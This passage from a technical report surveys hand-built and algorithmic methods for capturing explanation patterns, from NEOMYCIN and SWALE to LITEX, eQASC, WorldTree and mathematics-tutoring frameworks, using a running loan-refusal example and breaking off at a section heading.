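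*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) counts 74 meta-rules in NEOMYCIN, grouped into 30 tasks such as testing a hypothesis. The sample patient, Mary, is 42 and has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. When NEOMYCIN asks whether she has a fever, the user types WHY. The program replies that it is trying to decide whether Mary has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. Ten questions later, it asks whether a biopsy has ever shown granulomas (small clumps of inflamed tissue). This time it explains that it is trying to decide whether she has tuberculosis, which granulomas would make more likely. The task is the same, but the meta-rule differs because the second piece of evidence is weaker.

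In the terms used here, the meta-rules are an explanation strategy that someone has written out in full. Users can also ask for an abstract version of an explanation, with the slots left open. When a user asks why NEOMYCIN requested the severity of Mary's headache, the program normally answers that severity is a characterising feature of headache. The abstract version begins "A datum that can be requested is a characterizing feature of the recent finding", which can be reused in any field but is very hard to read.

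NEOMYCIN records every task it starts and every meta-rule that succeeds, and it builds each explanation from that record. The reason it prints is the condition that actually triggered the question, so its explanations are faithful by construction, unlike those of most systems in later sections.

This only holds for steps that the meta-rules control. Hasling and colleagues found that actions written in ordinary program code couldn't be explained properly, and they rewrote two such functions as tasks and meta-rules. Even then, part of the strategy stayed hidden, now in the order of the meta-rules. That order made the program consider rival diseases before subtypes of a disease, and Clancey concedes that this preference wasn't stated anywhere in NEOMYCIN.

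### Schank's explanation patterns

Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale University, introduced the term "explanation pattern" in a 1986 book. His patterns account for surprising events in the world, whereas NEOMYCIN's explanations account for what the program is doing. Schank started from the idea that people rarely explain anything from scratch. In *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer*, Schank and Leake (1989) call explanation patterns "fossilized explanations". They point out that someone asked why a team lost will usually pick a standard answer, such as that the players were overconfident, tired or injured.

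Each pattern has six parts, which they illustrate with "killed for the insurance money":

1. the kind of surprise it explains (an untimely death);
2. signs that it probably applies (the dead person was heavily insured, and the relatives didn't love him);
3. signs that it may be worth considering even if it doesn't apply directly (he was rich);
4. a chain of linked beliefs (the beneficiary dislikes him and wants money, the insurance pays out only if he dies, so the beneficiary kills him);
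5. a proverb or rule of thumb;
6. earlier cases that it explained.

This contains much more than "X exceeds limit L, which brings risk R", which corresponds only to the fourth part. The second and third parts specify when to use the pattern, so they also include some of the strategy.

The program that used these patterns, SWALE, was named after a racehorse found dead in his stall a week after winning the Belmont Stakes. Kass's *Modifying Explanations to Understand Stories* follows the program as it tries to explain the death. The program first retrieves a pattern for animals that die of illness, but drops it because Swale wasn't ill. It then searches using the case's unusual feature, death in top physical condition, and retrieves the pattern named after Jim Fixx, a running enthusiast who died of a heart attack. In that pattern, jogging is exertion, exertion exhausts the body, and exhaustion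 combined with a heart defect can cause a fatal heart attack.

SWALE rejects this pattern too, because the pattern requires a human jogger. But it classifies the failure as a role filled by the wrong kind of actor, and it has a repair for that type of failure. The program finds that the rest of the chain depends on the running involved in jogging, so it looks for something Swale does that also involves running. Its entries for Swale are racing and eating oats, so it chooses racing. The new explanation is that the exertion of running overtaxed a defective heart.

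The repair depends on the links between beliefs. If the pattern contained only "joggers sometimes die of heart attacks", the program could not work out that running mattered and being human did not. A bank's patterns would benefit from the same detail. Unlike a bare limit on the repayment share, a pattern that links a high share to default because it leaves too little money for emergencies could be adapted for an applicant with large savings.

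The Swale run is weak evidence because the team wrote the patterns themselves and included several about premature death. Kass says they were much more interested in producing interesting hypotheses than in avoiding bad ones. In another of SWALE's patterns, too much sex causes death. Racehorses are kept celibate until they retire, so a repair replaces having sex with thinking about it, and the program then searches for a way that thinking about sex could kill a horse. Kass admits that this type of repair often makes no sense and leaves it to a separate part of the program to judge the result. Schank and Leake also accept that a pattern may be incoherent and still guide how someone explains things. One of their examples is a veteran's view that the young should fight a war because his generation did.

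SWALE stores its new explanations for future use. Explanation-based generalisation is a method for deciding how far to generalise from a single explained case. The next section covers this and other algorithms for finding patterns.

### Argumentation schemes

The philosopher Douglas Walton came to the same material by studying everyday argument. He catalogued dozens of common forms, which he called argumentation schemes, and gave each one a set of critical questions. An argument that fits a scheme gives a provisional reason to accept its conclusion, but that reason no longer holds if one of the scheme's questions has no good answer.

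The scheme closest to the loan officers' notes is the argument from negative consequences:

- Premise: if someone does A, bad consequences will plausibly follow.
- Conclusion: therefore, A should not be done.

It has three critical questions:

1. How likely are these consequences?
2. What evidence supports the claim that they will follow, and is it strong enough?
3. Are there consequences on the other side that should count as well?

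The explanation "Half her pay would go straight out again on debt. One bad month and she misses a payment" fits this scheme, with lending as A and a missed payment as the consequence. A reviewer could ask how often borrowers who spend this share of their pay on debt miss payments. The tetracycline rule also fits, and the third question shows when to break it. Clancey remarks that blackened teeth won't kill a child but the infection might, so a doctor who understands the rule may have to prescribe the drug anyway.

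The critical questions are the most useful addition here for checking a machine's explanations, because they spell out what would undermine each kind of reason. But they only test whether the reason is good, not whether the machine used it. The bank's postcode machine, for example, could print an argument about repayments that satisfies all three questions even if it decided by postcode.

### How radiologists convince each other

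Walton's schemes are so general that they leave out what specialists in a given field accept as evidence. Kaufman and Kirsh (2023) studied this in radiology in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*. They looked at how radiologists show one another that a diagnosis is valid, and contrasted this with what explanation software usually offers, such as a heat map laid over the scan.

A heat map can show that a machine's answer depended on a spot in the left lung, but not that the spot's edge is ragged or that a ragged edge suggests cancer. Kaufman and Kirsh argue that machine explanations in radiology fail to win trust because they don't cover the evidence for a classification in a way practitioners find intuitive. They propose that explanations modelled on human reasoning and justification may be more useful and trustworthy.

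The proposal is reasonable, but a case study of how experts persuade each other can't establish it. Copying this kind of persuasion is also slightly dangerous. A radiologist who points to a ragged edge has usually seen it, and her colleague can look for himself. But a machine could learn to mention ragged edges whenever it reports cancer, even when the scan shows none, and a busy reader might not check.

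### Eight categories for explanations of the same answer

*LITEX* (2025) is the most recent and most systematic of these hand-built schemes. It sorts explanations for natural language inference, a standard language task. In this task, someone reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The sentence pairs come from the e-SNLI dataset, and each pair in the study has three written explanations and the words the annotators highlighted.

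The researchers wanted to capture differences between people who agree on the answer. In one of their examples, two annotators highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but gave different reasons. One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

*LITEX* has eight categories. The first six rely only on the text, and the last two rely on knowledge of the world. The examples below are invented and all use the premise "A woman in a red coat is walking her dog in the snow."

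| Category | What the explanation relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Two expressions refer to the same person or thing | "She" is the woman in the red coat. |
| Syntactic | A change of sentence structure that keeps the meaning | "The dog is being walked by a woman" is the same sentence in the passive. |
| Semantic | Related meanings of words | A dog is an animal. |
| Pragmatic | Something implied or presupposed | "Her dog" implies that she has a dog. |
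| Absence of mention | Information missing from the premise | Nothing tells us the dog is old. |
| Logical structure conflict | Things that exclude each other | She can't be walking and sitting at the same time. |
| Factual knowledge | Common facts from everyday experience | Snow is cold. |
| Inferential knowledge | Customs, norms and typical causes | People usually walk their dogs near home. |

These categories are broader than explanation patterns. "Absence of mention" is close to a pattern with one slot, but "inferential knowledge", the most common category with 31 percent of the explanations, covers many forms of argument.

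One trained annotator sorted the explanations for 1,002 sentence pairs. There were 3,006 of them, which became 3,108 after the researchers split long ones that contained several inferences. To check that the categories didn't depend on one person's judgement, a second annotator joined the first in sorting 201 explanations from 67 other pairs. The researchers measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

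κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The result was 0.862, which is high. If chance alone would produce 20 percent agreement, this would mean the annotators agreed on about 89 percent of cases. The result shows that two people can apply the categories consistently, but not that the categories match how anyone reached an answer, and the e-SNLI annotators wrote their explanations after the fact.

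Of the 1,002 pairs, 613 (61.2 percent) had explanations in more than one category, and 139 of those had explanations in three or more. Splitting the long explanations can account for only part of this. It added 102 pieces, so at least 511 pairs, just over half, would have had more than one category without it. The share of pairs with more than one category was highest for entailment (78 percent) and lowest for neutral pairs (48 percent). This makes sense, because there is often little to say about a neutral pair except that the premise doesn't mention something.

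The finding complicates the notation in which a strategy takes a case *x* and a decision *y* and returns one pattern *z*, because for most of these pairs, people who agreed on *y* gave different kinds of explanations. A designer who trains a machine on all the explanations has to decide whether it should imitate one person, choose the most common kind, or offer several.

### Steering language models with the categories

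The researchers then tested whether the categories help language models write explanations like people's. They used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Llama-3.3-70B, which newer models have since overtaken. They gave each model a sentence pair with its correct label and asked it to write several explanations.

The baseline prompt contained nothing else. In the highlight setup, the model first predicted which words a person would highlight and then wrote explanations based on them. Two taxonomy setups gave the model descriptions of the eight categories and one example of each. In the two-stage version, the model chose a category and then wrote the explanation in a separate step, while the end-to-end version combined both steps in one prompt.

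The researchers compared each generated explanation with the human explanations for the same pair and kept the score for the closest match. The table shows two of their measures, and higher is better for both. BLEU counts shared words and short phrases. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts and is meant to capture similar meanings expressed in different words.

| Model | Setup | BLEU | Cosine similarity |
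|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 0.051 | 0.556 |
| | Highlights | 0.051 | 0.554 |
| | Taxonomy, two-stage | 0.071 | 0.593 |
| | Taxonomy, end-to-end | 0.074 | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | Baseline | 0.042 | 0.428 |
| | Highlights | 0.034 | 0.464 |
| | Taxonomy, two-stage | 0.057 | 0.544 |
| | Taxonomy, end-to-end | 0.063 | 0.556 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Baseline | 0.046 | 0.466 |
| | Highlights | 0.031 | 0.367 |
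| | Taxonomy, two-stage | 0.078 | 0.609 |
| | Taxonomy, end-to-end | 0.047 | 0.505 |

Each model improved on its baseline when it used the better of its taxonomy setups. BLEU rose by about 45 percent for GPT-4o, 50 percent for DeepSeek-v3 and 70 percent for Llama. But all the BLEU scores were still low, and GPT-4o's gain in cosine similarity was modest. For Llama, the end-to-end setup barely changed BLEU (0.047 against 0.046) and slightly reduced single-word overlap compared with the baseline. Highlights mostly didn't help, and they made Llama's results clearly worse.

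Some of the gain may come from the examples in the prompts rather than the categories. The taxonomy prompts contained eight real explanations from the dataset, typing errors included, while the baseline prompt had no examples. Seeing these explanations makes it easier for a model to imitate the annotators' style. Llama's end-to-end result suggests that examples alone aren't enough, since that prompt had them too, but a baseline with eight uncategorised examples would have tested this more directly.

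The researchers also measured how much of the human variety the models reproduced. They placed all the explanations for a pair on a two-dimensional map, with similar texts close together, and drew a boundary around the model's explanations. In the baseline setup, at least one human explanation fell inside the boundary for 22 percent of pairs with GPT-4o, 21 percent with DeepSeek-v3 and 15 percent with Llama. With the end-to-end taxonomy prompt, this rose to 56, 62 and 65 percent, so Llama had the highest coverage even though this setup hardly improved its wording.

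These gains look larger than they are. Asking for eight kinds of explanation spreads a model's answers out, and a wider boundary encloses more points of every sort. Only about 6 percent of the area inside GPT-4o's boundary overlapped with the area the human explanations covered, with or without the taxonomy. The overlap improved for the other two models but stayed below 6 percent. The measure can't show whether the other 94 percent of GPT-4o's area contains good explanations that no annotator thought of or bad ones.

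None of these measures tests whether an explanation is correct, so a model can score well by closely matching weak human reasoning. In one of the study's examples, the premise describes a person standing outside with a pile of coconuts on the ground, and the hypothesis is that a person is near a pile of coconuts. A model with the taxonomy prompt wrote that standing outside "implies proximity to the objects on the ground". This is false, because a person can stand outside without being near those objects. The researchers still count it as capturing the essence of a human explanation, which was that a person near the pile would be outside. That explanation is also weak, and the model's version reverses it.

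The experiment doesn't test faithfulness either, because the models were given the label and made no decision of their own. They were like the officer who opens a file marked "refused" and explains why.

### Cost, boundaries and coverage

Hand-built schemes take a lot of expert time. Converting MYCIN's rules for NEOMYCIN took many hours with the people who had written them, because outsiders found it hard to tell what each condition was for. Clancey thought a stricter notation would help in future but might turn the expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge", a job that takes patience and assistance.

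Once the categories exist, software can do some of the sorting, though not reliably. In the *LITEX* study, the best classifier trained on half of the labelled explanations got 70 percent of the rest right. GPT-4o, given only descriptions and two examples per category, got 58 percent right. GPT-3.5 got 30.5 percent, slightly less than if it had answered "inferential knowledge" every time.

Part of the trouble is that people also find some categories hard to tell apart. *LITEX* classes "fire is hot" as factual knowledge and the impropriety of wearing white to a funeral as inferential. The explanation that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska could be a fact about the weather or a custom about clothes. When two annotators sorted the same explanations, one labelled as factual only 65 percent of those the other had. Overall agreement was high because categories such as "absence of mention" are easy.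 A high average can hide an unreliable category, which matters if a regulator cares about that category.

A library also can't contain patterns its builders never thought of. Kass says that a complete system should build a new pattern from basic rules of inference when it finds none it can adapt, but SWALE couldn't do this. Clancey describes a meningitis outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area that occurred after freak winds carried in an organism people normally caught in the San Joaquin Valley. A doctor could work this out from how infections spread, but MYCIN's rules didn't account for wind. *LITEX* is limited to reasoning that annotators put into words.

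Adding detail to a pattern doesn't always make it better. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) discusses NEOMYCIN's rule of asking a general question before a specific one. Designers could replace this rule with the exact conditions that make the general question worth asking first, such as when the doctor is in a hurry and looking for something rare. The program would then need data on how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry, and it would no longer ask the general question first in situations nobody had foreseen.

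### Moving to another field

NEOMYCIN's meta-rules were meant to transfer to other fields. A reprint of the original NEOMYCIN paper describes them as a generic procedure that makes it easier to build knowledge bases for related problems, but its example is another diagnostic program, which is a fairly similar task. Clancey later said it had been misleading to describe the strategy as "domain-independent", and preferred "domain-general". The meta-rules use variables in place of medical terms, but they work only if someone has sorted the new field's facts into causes, subtypes and unusual cases. A bank, for example, could adopt the habit of asking general questions first within a day, but it would need much longer to label everything that leads people to default.

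*LITEX* would transfer worse, because most of its categories describe relations between two sentences. "Absence of mention" would suit a loan refusal where the bank couldn't verify the applicant's income, but "Syntactic" would be useless, because loan decisions don't depend on sentence structure. Walton's schemes apply most widely but are the least specific. The argument from negative consequences covers loans, antibiotics and most other decisions to refuse something, but it doesn't help decide which consequences matter. Researchers who wanted a scheme for mathematics tutors ended up building a new three-step framework with the tutors.

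## Extracting explanation patterns by algorithm

Hand-built schemes take experts' time in every new field, so researchers have also tried to automate the abstraction. The hard part is deciding which details of an explanation to drop. To do this, a program can use a theory of the field, check which words repeat, or count the features that many explanations share.

### Generalising from a proof

Explanation-based generalisation relies on a theory. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, describe how a program can learn a general rule from one example if it can first prove that the example qualifies. One of their illustrations is learning to recognise a cup. The program starts with a definition by function, under which a cup is a liftable, stable, open vessel. This is little use to a vision system, which can detect a handle but not liftability. The program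 therefore has to restate the definition in terms of an object's structure, and it has three rules to help:

- A light object with a handle is liftable.
- An object with a flat bottom is stable.
- An object with a hollow that points upward is an open vessel.

These rules are its domain theory. The example is a cup that belongs to someone called Edgar. The program then takes three steps.

1. It proves that Edgar's cup is a cup. The object is light and has a handle, so it is liftable. Its flat bottom makes it stable, and its upward-pointing hollow makes it an open vessel.
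2. It keeps the facts that the proof used and discards the rest, such as the cup's colour and owner.
3. It replaces this particular cup and its parts with variables. The result is that any X is a cup if X is light and has a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow.

Replacing particulars with variables is enough for the cup, but not in general. In the second loan applicant's file, repayments of 1,080 on an income of 2,400 come to 45 percent, which is above the bank's limit of 40. If a program turns every number into a variable, the resulting rule omits the fact that the 45 came from dividing repayments by income, and it allows any value for the limit. Mitchell and colleagues therefore have the program work backwards through the proof, one rule at a time, and record the conditions for applying each rule. For the loan, this gives "refuse if repayments divided by income exceed 0.4",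 with 0.4 kept as a constant. In their example, about stacking a box safely on an end table, the program learns that the box's volume times its density must be less than 5, the default weight of an end table.

The method needs a complete domain theory, one that contains every rule the proof requires. Mitchell and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic for most real-world tasks. Nobody has a theory that can prove why a stock doubled in a year, although even a weak one suggests that the company's cash matters and its president's middle initial doesn't. Other theories are complete but too slow to use, such as the rules of chess when judging an opening move. A bank has a complete theory of its own policy but not of its borrowers, so a program could prove that the 40 percent rule requires refusing the second applicant but couldn't prove that she would have defaulted.

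Everything the program learns already follows from its theory, so it can't discover a reason that the theory leaves out. Suppose an untidy form put an officer off an applicant. The bank's rules don't cover untidiness, so the program would discard that detail along with the applicant's name and produce a proof about repayments.

A crude theory can also produce bad rules. The cup problem comes from an earlier program, ANALOGY, which had no general rules. It inferred that a handle makes a cup liftable by comparing the cup with a suitcase, and applied what held for suitcases to everything. DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, describe a cup with a suitcase handle, like a small pail. It satisfies the learned definition but is hard to drink from, because the hand on the handle gets in the way. Adding "easy to drink from" to the definition wouldn't solve this by itself, because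 the problem is how lifting and drinking interact. They suggest letting the program make such mistakes and then search its proof for the step responsible, which here would be the rule about handles.

DeJong and Mooney also hoped to learn from experts without questioning them. Their program observes an expert solving a problem and uses its theory to explain why each action made sense. This avoids the unreliable answers people give to "why" questions, but the explanation comes from the program's theory, and the expert may have had other reasons. They also want the program to replace the expert's wasteful steps with better ones where it can, which is sensible for learning to solve problems but a poor way to record how the expert decided.

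### Replacing repeated words

Delexicalisation needs no theory at all. Jhamtani and Clark (2020), in *Learning to Explain*, applied it to multiple-choice questions that take two facts to answer. One question asks what can cause a forest fire, and the correct answer is static electricity. The explanation is a short chain:

- Static electricity can cause sparks.
- Sparks can start a forest fire.
- So static electricity can cause a forest fire.

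A program labels the parts of speech and looks for nouns that occur in at least two of the three sentences, ignoring word endings. It treats any article or adjective in front of a noun as part of the same phrase. "Static electricity", "sparks" and "forest fire" each occur twice, so the program replaces them with variables: "X can cause Y, Y can start Z, so X can cause Z." Jhamtani and Clark call this pattern a generalised reasoning chain.

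The algorithm doesn't replace nouns that occur only once with variables, which can expose a bad argument. In one invalid chain, the conclusion is that sponges eat krill and plankton, because whales eat them and sponges contain microscopic animals. Its generalised form begins "Whales eat X" and ends "Z eat X", and nothing in between connects Z to whales.

Jhamtani and Clark built a dataset called eQASC to find out whether the generalised form helps a machine recognise good explanations. A search program retrieved up to ten chains for each correct answer from a collection of 17 million sentences, and three crowd workers judged each chain. This produced 98,780 chains, of which about a quarter were valid. The workers' agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.37), so the labels are noisy. The researchers then trained two classifiers based on BERT, an early language model, one on the original sentences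 and the other on the generalised chains.

| Test | Measure | Search ranking alone | Original chains | Generalised chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eQASC | Questions with a valid chain ranked first | 47% | 55% | 54% |
| eQASC | F1, which combines missed valid chains and false alarms | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| eQASC-perturbed | Chains whose score didn't change after a harmless edit | – | 0.23% | 40.8% |
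| eOBQA | Questions with a valid chain ranked first | 70% | 85% | 89% |
| eOBQA | Chance of scoring a valid chain above an invalid one | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Generalising didn't help on the main test. The classifier did slightly worse than with the original sentences, although the gap is small considering that it never saw the repeated nouns. (The highest possible score in the first row is 76 percent, because the search found no valid chain for the other questions.)

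The clear gain was in consistency. For eQASC-perturbed, crowd workers edited 855 valid chains by swapping a shared word or phrase, such as "amphibians" for "frogs", while keeping the chain valid. The generalised classifier gave many more of these chains exactly the same score after the edit. Much of this consistency is automatic, because generalisation replaces both "amphibians" and "frogs" with X, and it doesn't show that the scores are correct.

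The results were mixed on eOBQA, a set of questions that neither classifier had trained on. The generalised classifier more often ranked a valid chain first, but that comparison covers only questions with at least one valid chain. The dataset has about 95 valid chains, so a difference of four percentage points is at most about four questions.

The classifier's mistakes are more informative about patterns than its scores. Jhamtani and Clark looked at the 50 invalid chains it had rated most highly and attributed about 45 percent of them to over-generalisation. One pattern was "X contains Y, Z are in X, so Z are in Y". Crowd workers could accept it in the form "cells contain nuclei, proteins are in cells, so proteins are in nuclei". But the same pattern also leads from "smog contains ozone" and "particulates are in smog" to the false conclusion "particulates are in ozone".

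The pattern is invalid, because a protein can be in a cell without being in the nucleus. People probably accept the first chain because they already know its conclusion is true. Without the nouns, the classifier can't use that knowledge and can only learn how often chains of this form turned out to be good. Safer-looking patterns have the same weakness. One of the highest-scoring was "X is used for Y, Z are X, so Z are used for Y". Knives are used for buttering toast and scalpels are knives, but scalpels aren't used for buttering toast.

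### Asking people for the general rule

Both failures come from slots that accept anything. In *GLUCOSE*, Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues (2020) left the generalising to people, who can say what belongs in a slot. Crowd workers read a five-sentence children's story and explained one of its sentences twice, first for that story and then as a general rule. In one story, a car turns in front of a boy, Gage, who turns his bike sharply. The specific explanation for his turn is that he wanted safety, and the general rule is that someone who wants safety moves away from something dangerous.

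The slots in these rules have labels such as "Someone", "Something" and "Somewhere", and workers could attach a condition to them, such as "that is dangerous" here. A similar condition could have limited the smog pattern to cases where Z is in the part of X called Y, but applying the pattern would then prove nothing new.

Workers considered ten dimensions of explanation for each sentence and could mark any of them as not applicable.

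| What led to the event | What came of it |
|---|---|
| An event that caused or enabled it | An event that it caused or enabled |
| An emotion or basic drive that motivated it | An emotion that it caused |
| A location that enabled it | A change of location |
| A possession that enabled it | A change of possession |
| Another attribute that enabled it | Another change in an attribute |

In total, 371 workers covered 4,881 stories and wrote about 335,000 pairs of a specific explanation and a general rule. The researchers count each explanation and each rule separately, so they report the size as about 670,000.

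The researchers designed the task to make explanations this uniform. After pilot studies, they concluded that free text would vary too much, so they had workers fill in separate boxes for subject, verb, object and preposition. They also cut the original 18 dimensions to the ten that workers could reliably tell apart, and put causing and enabling in one category because workers disagreed about which was which. That distinction might matter to a bank, because high repayments enable a default, while losing a job can cause one.

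The workers were explaining what fictional characters did, so their rules record which causes people find plausible. But a model trained on the rules doesn't depend on a fixed library. Mostafazadeh and colleagues report that the language models of the time were poor at producing such explanations, but that after training on GLUCOSE they could explain new stories about as well as people could.

### Kitcher's patterns in science exams

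Counting is another way to find patterns, and Kitcher's view that science should derive many phenomena from few argument patterns gives a reason to try it. Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, illustrate such a pattern with sickle-cell anaemia, which develops in organisms homozygous for the sickling allele (carrying two copies of that gene variant). Replacing the specific allele and disease with variables gives "organisms homozygous for A develop P". Like the conditions in GLUCOSE, the filling instructions restrict what can fill the pattern, since A must be an allele and P a physical trait.

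Between two theories that cover the same phenomena, Kitcher prefers the one that needs fewer premises, which removes irrelevant facts. If a man takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant, his being a man is enough to explain it, and adding the pills makes the explanation worse. Preferring theories that cover more phenomena is supposed to rule out backward explanations too, since backward patterns supposedly cover fewer cases, but the astronomer who works from the planets' future positions challenges that claim.

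WorldTree is a corpus for studying reuse of this kind. It consists of questions from science exams, each with an explanation made of separate facts, six on average and sometimes about 20. One question asks for an example of a force producing heat, and the answer is two sticks getting warm when rubbed together. Its explanation has five facts:

- A stick is a kind of object.
- To rub together means to move against.
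- Friction is a kind of force.
- Friction occurs when two objects' surfaces move against each other.
- Friction causes the temperature of an object to increase.

The corpus labels a fact as central if it explains the concept the question tests. Grounding facts, such as "sticks are objects", connect the central facts to the question.

Valentino and Freitas counted which facts recurred in a version with 2,206 explanations. The most common central fact, that a liquid becomes a gas when it gains heat energy, appeared in 33 of them, while most central facts were much rarer. They also linked facts that shared words and counted the recurring pairs. By far the most common pair of grounding facts was two statements of the form "_ is a kind of _", which occurred 524 times and can link a tree to a plant and a plant to an organism. A more specific pair, which occurred 14 times, combines "metal is a kind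 of material" with the fact that an object has the properties of the material it is made of. Replacing "metal" with a variable gives an explanation pattern that could explain why a spoon conducts heat or why a window is transparent.

They conclude that unification emerges in such corpora even when nobody intends it. That conclusion is too strong, because WorldTree's design encourages reuse. Annotators reused existing sentences where possible, and the exams repeatedly cover the same syllabus. The counts show which facts are useful for explaining exam answers, but they are weak evidence that people would rely on so few if left to themselves.

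### A score for candidate facts

Valentino, Thayaparan and Freitas (2020), in *Unification-based Reconstruction of Multi-hop Explanations for Science Questions*, had already turned Kitcher's idea into a formula. Their program takes a question together with its answer, *h*, and gives every fact *f* in the corpus a score:

score(*h*, *f*) = λ · *rs*(*h*, *f*) + (1 − λ) · *us*(*h*, *f*)

The relevance score, *rs*, is high when the fact shares informative words with the question and answer. The unification score, *us*, depends on the *k* most similar questions that already have explanations. The program picks out those whose explanations contain *f* and adds up their similarities to the new question:

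*us*(*h*, *f*) = Σ sim(*h*, *h*′)

Here *h*′ stands for each of the questions picked out. The researchers set λ at 0.83 and *k* at 100.

A small example with invented numbers and *k* = 3 shows the effect. The fact "friction causes the temperature of an object to increase" shares almost no words with the question about the sticks, so its relevance is 0.05. "A fire produces heat" scores higher, at 0.20. The three most similar questions are about rubbing sandpaper on wood (similarity 0.6), a force that produces heat (0.5) and a pan on a stove (0.3). The friction fact appears in the explanations for the first two, and the fire fact appears in none of the three.

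- Friction: 0.83 × 0.05 + 0.17 × (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.229
- Fire: 0.83 × 0.20 + 0.17 × 0 = 0.166

The fact about friction ranks higher, although it would have ranked lower on relevance alone. In the actual experiment, the unification score moved this fact from 1,472nd place to 21st.

Valentino and colleagues measured the rankings with mean average precision, which is 100 when every correct fact ranks above every incorrect one. On the test questions, relevance alone scored 43.0, unification alone 22.9 and the two together 50.8. The best system based on BERT scored 56.3, but took about ten hours on a specialised processor for questions that the formula handled in 30 seconds on an ordinary one. The formula helped most with facts about causes, processes and conditions, where precision rose from 24.8 to 36.8. For facts that shared no words with the question, it rose only from 7.1 to 11.2. These last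 two comparisons use the questions on which the researchers chose λ and *k*, so they may slightly overstate the gains.

The chosen facts also helped BERT answer questions. Its accuracy rose from 41.8 percent without any facts to 51.6 percent with the top three by combined score. The top three by relevance alone gave 49.4 percent, so most of the gain came without unification. Unification mattered more with ten facts. Accuracy was 45.1 percent with ten chosen by combined score and 31.8 percent with ten chosen by relevance alone, well below the result without any facts.

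The formula captures only part of Kitcher's view. He values theories that connect seemingly unrelated phenomena, such as planetary orbits and falling apples, while the unification score counts only the most similar questions. The formula also scores each fact separately, so a set of popular facts may not form an argument.

### A frequent reason in the wrong case

The formula does not check whether a fact applies to the case being explained. Suppose a bank uses it to explain why an officer refused the fourth applicant. She would spend only 30 percent of her income on repayments, but she missed three payments last year. The three most similar files, with similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, are all refusals that officers explained by citing the 40 percent limit. In her file, the limit has a relevance of 0.10 and the missed payments have one of 0.35.

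- Limit: 0.83 × 0.10 + 0.17 × (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6) = 0.440
- Missed payments: 0.83 × 0.35 + 0.17 × 0 = 0.291

The program cites a limit that she didn't exceed. A bad choice in WorldTree usually makes an explanation irrelevant, because the facts are general truths about the world, but at the bank it produces a false statement about a person. Applicants whose decisions had unusual reasons are most at risk of this error, because few earlier explanations support the right reason and many support a wrong one.

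Filling the slots before accepting a pattern would prevent this error. The program would check whether 30 exceeds 40, find that it doesn't, and move on to the missed payments. This is the proof step from explanation-based generalisation. Mitchell and colleagues describe an early attempt to combine it with counting, in which a system called UNIMEM searched the voting records of members of Congress for regularities, such as midwesterners voting for farm subsidies, and then tried to explain each one from a theory. A bank could do the same with its officers' notes, keeping only the frequent patterns that its rules support. But this would again remove reasons that officers had and the rules don't mention.

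### From selecting facts to writing explanations

Few researchers would now start by ranking a fixed list of facts. *Reasoning with Natural Language Explanations*, a tutorial by Valentino and Freitas (2024), describes how researchers next trained models on people's explanations so that the models could write their own, and then turned to prompting large language models, which can explain an answer without special training. Invented facts and unfaithful explanations remain problems. Reuse counts are still one way to guide the search for supporting facts.

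Some of the newer systems in the tutorial return to proofs by combining a language model with a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises. A prover would reject the chain about smog, and would also reject the one about proteins unless someone added the missing premise. The language model can supply premises that nobody wrote down in advance, which reduces the need for a complete theory. But the prover doesn't check whether the premises are true. If the model writes that the fourth applicant's repayments are 45 percent of her income, the prover will accept the refusal even if that figure is wrong.

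Language models can also take over the abstracting step itself, by reading a set of experts' decisions and proposing the strategy behind them.

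## Inferring experts' strategies with language models: the case of mathematics tutoring

In mathematics tutoring, one team of researchers asked experts to describe their strategies, and another used a language model to infer the strategies from the same experts' replies to students. Either account can guide a tutor responding to a student's mistake, so the two can be compared directly.

A tutor's reply explains mathematics, whereas the loan officers' notes explain the officers' own decisions. But the tutor still has to choose a form of explanation and the facts to include, and both teams wanted to capture that choice.

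### Interviews with four teachers

*Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses chats from an online tutoring service for American children in grades one to five. The tutors were mostly novices, who responded to many mistakes with template replies. When one student answered 15 − 6 with "it is 11?", the tutor wrote, "That was a good effort."

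The researchers developed a method they call Bridge, which applies cognitive task analysis to replies like this one. Two experienced maths teachers rewrote the novices' replies to make them more useful and caring. In regular meetings, a researcher asked them what they had noticed about each mistake, how they wanted to react, and why. Two more teachers then tried out the resulting framework, which has three steps:

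1. **Error.** Judge how well the student understands. The seven options include guessing, misreading the question, making a careless slip and having the right idea.
2. **Strategy.** Choose a kind of reply. The eleven options include explaining a concept, giving a hint and simplifying the question.
3. **Intention.** Decide what the reply is for. The eleven options include motivating the student, hinting at the mistake and diagnosing it.

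A strategy in Bridge is closer to what this report calls an explanation pattern. A full explanation strategy would also include a rule for choosing a kind of reply based on the student's error. Bridge has no such rule. It has three lists of options, and the teacher still has to choose from them.

The choices themselves are in the dataset. Teachers applied the framework to 700 conversations on 120 lesson topics, and for each one they recorded an error, a strategy, an intention and their own reply. Wang and colleagues model an expert's reply as depending on all of these:

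reply ~ *p*(reply | conversation, error, strategy, intention)

Two teachers who read the same conversation may reply differently because one thinks the student guessed and the other thinks she made a careless mistake. Someone who sees only the replies has to infer what each teacher thought.

### GPT-4 with and without the teachers' decisions

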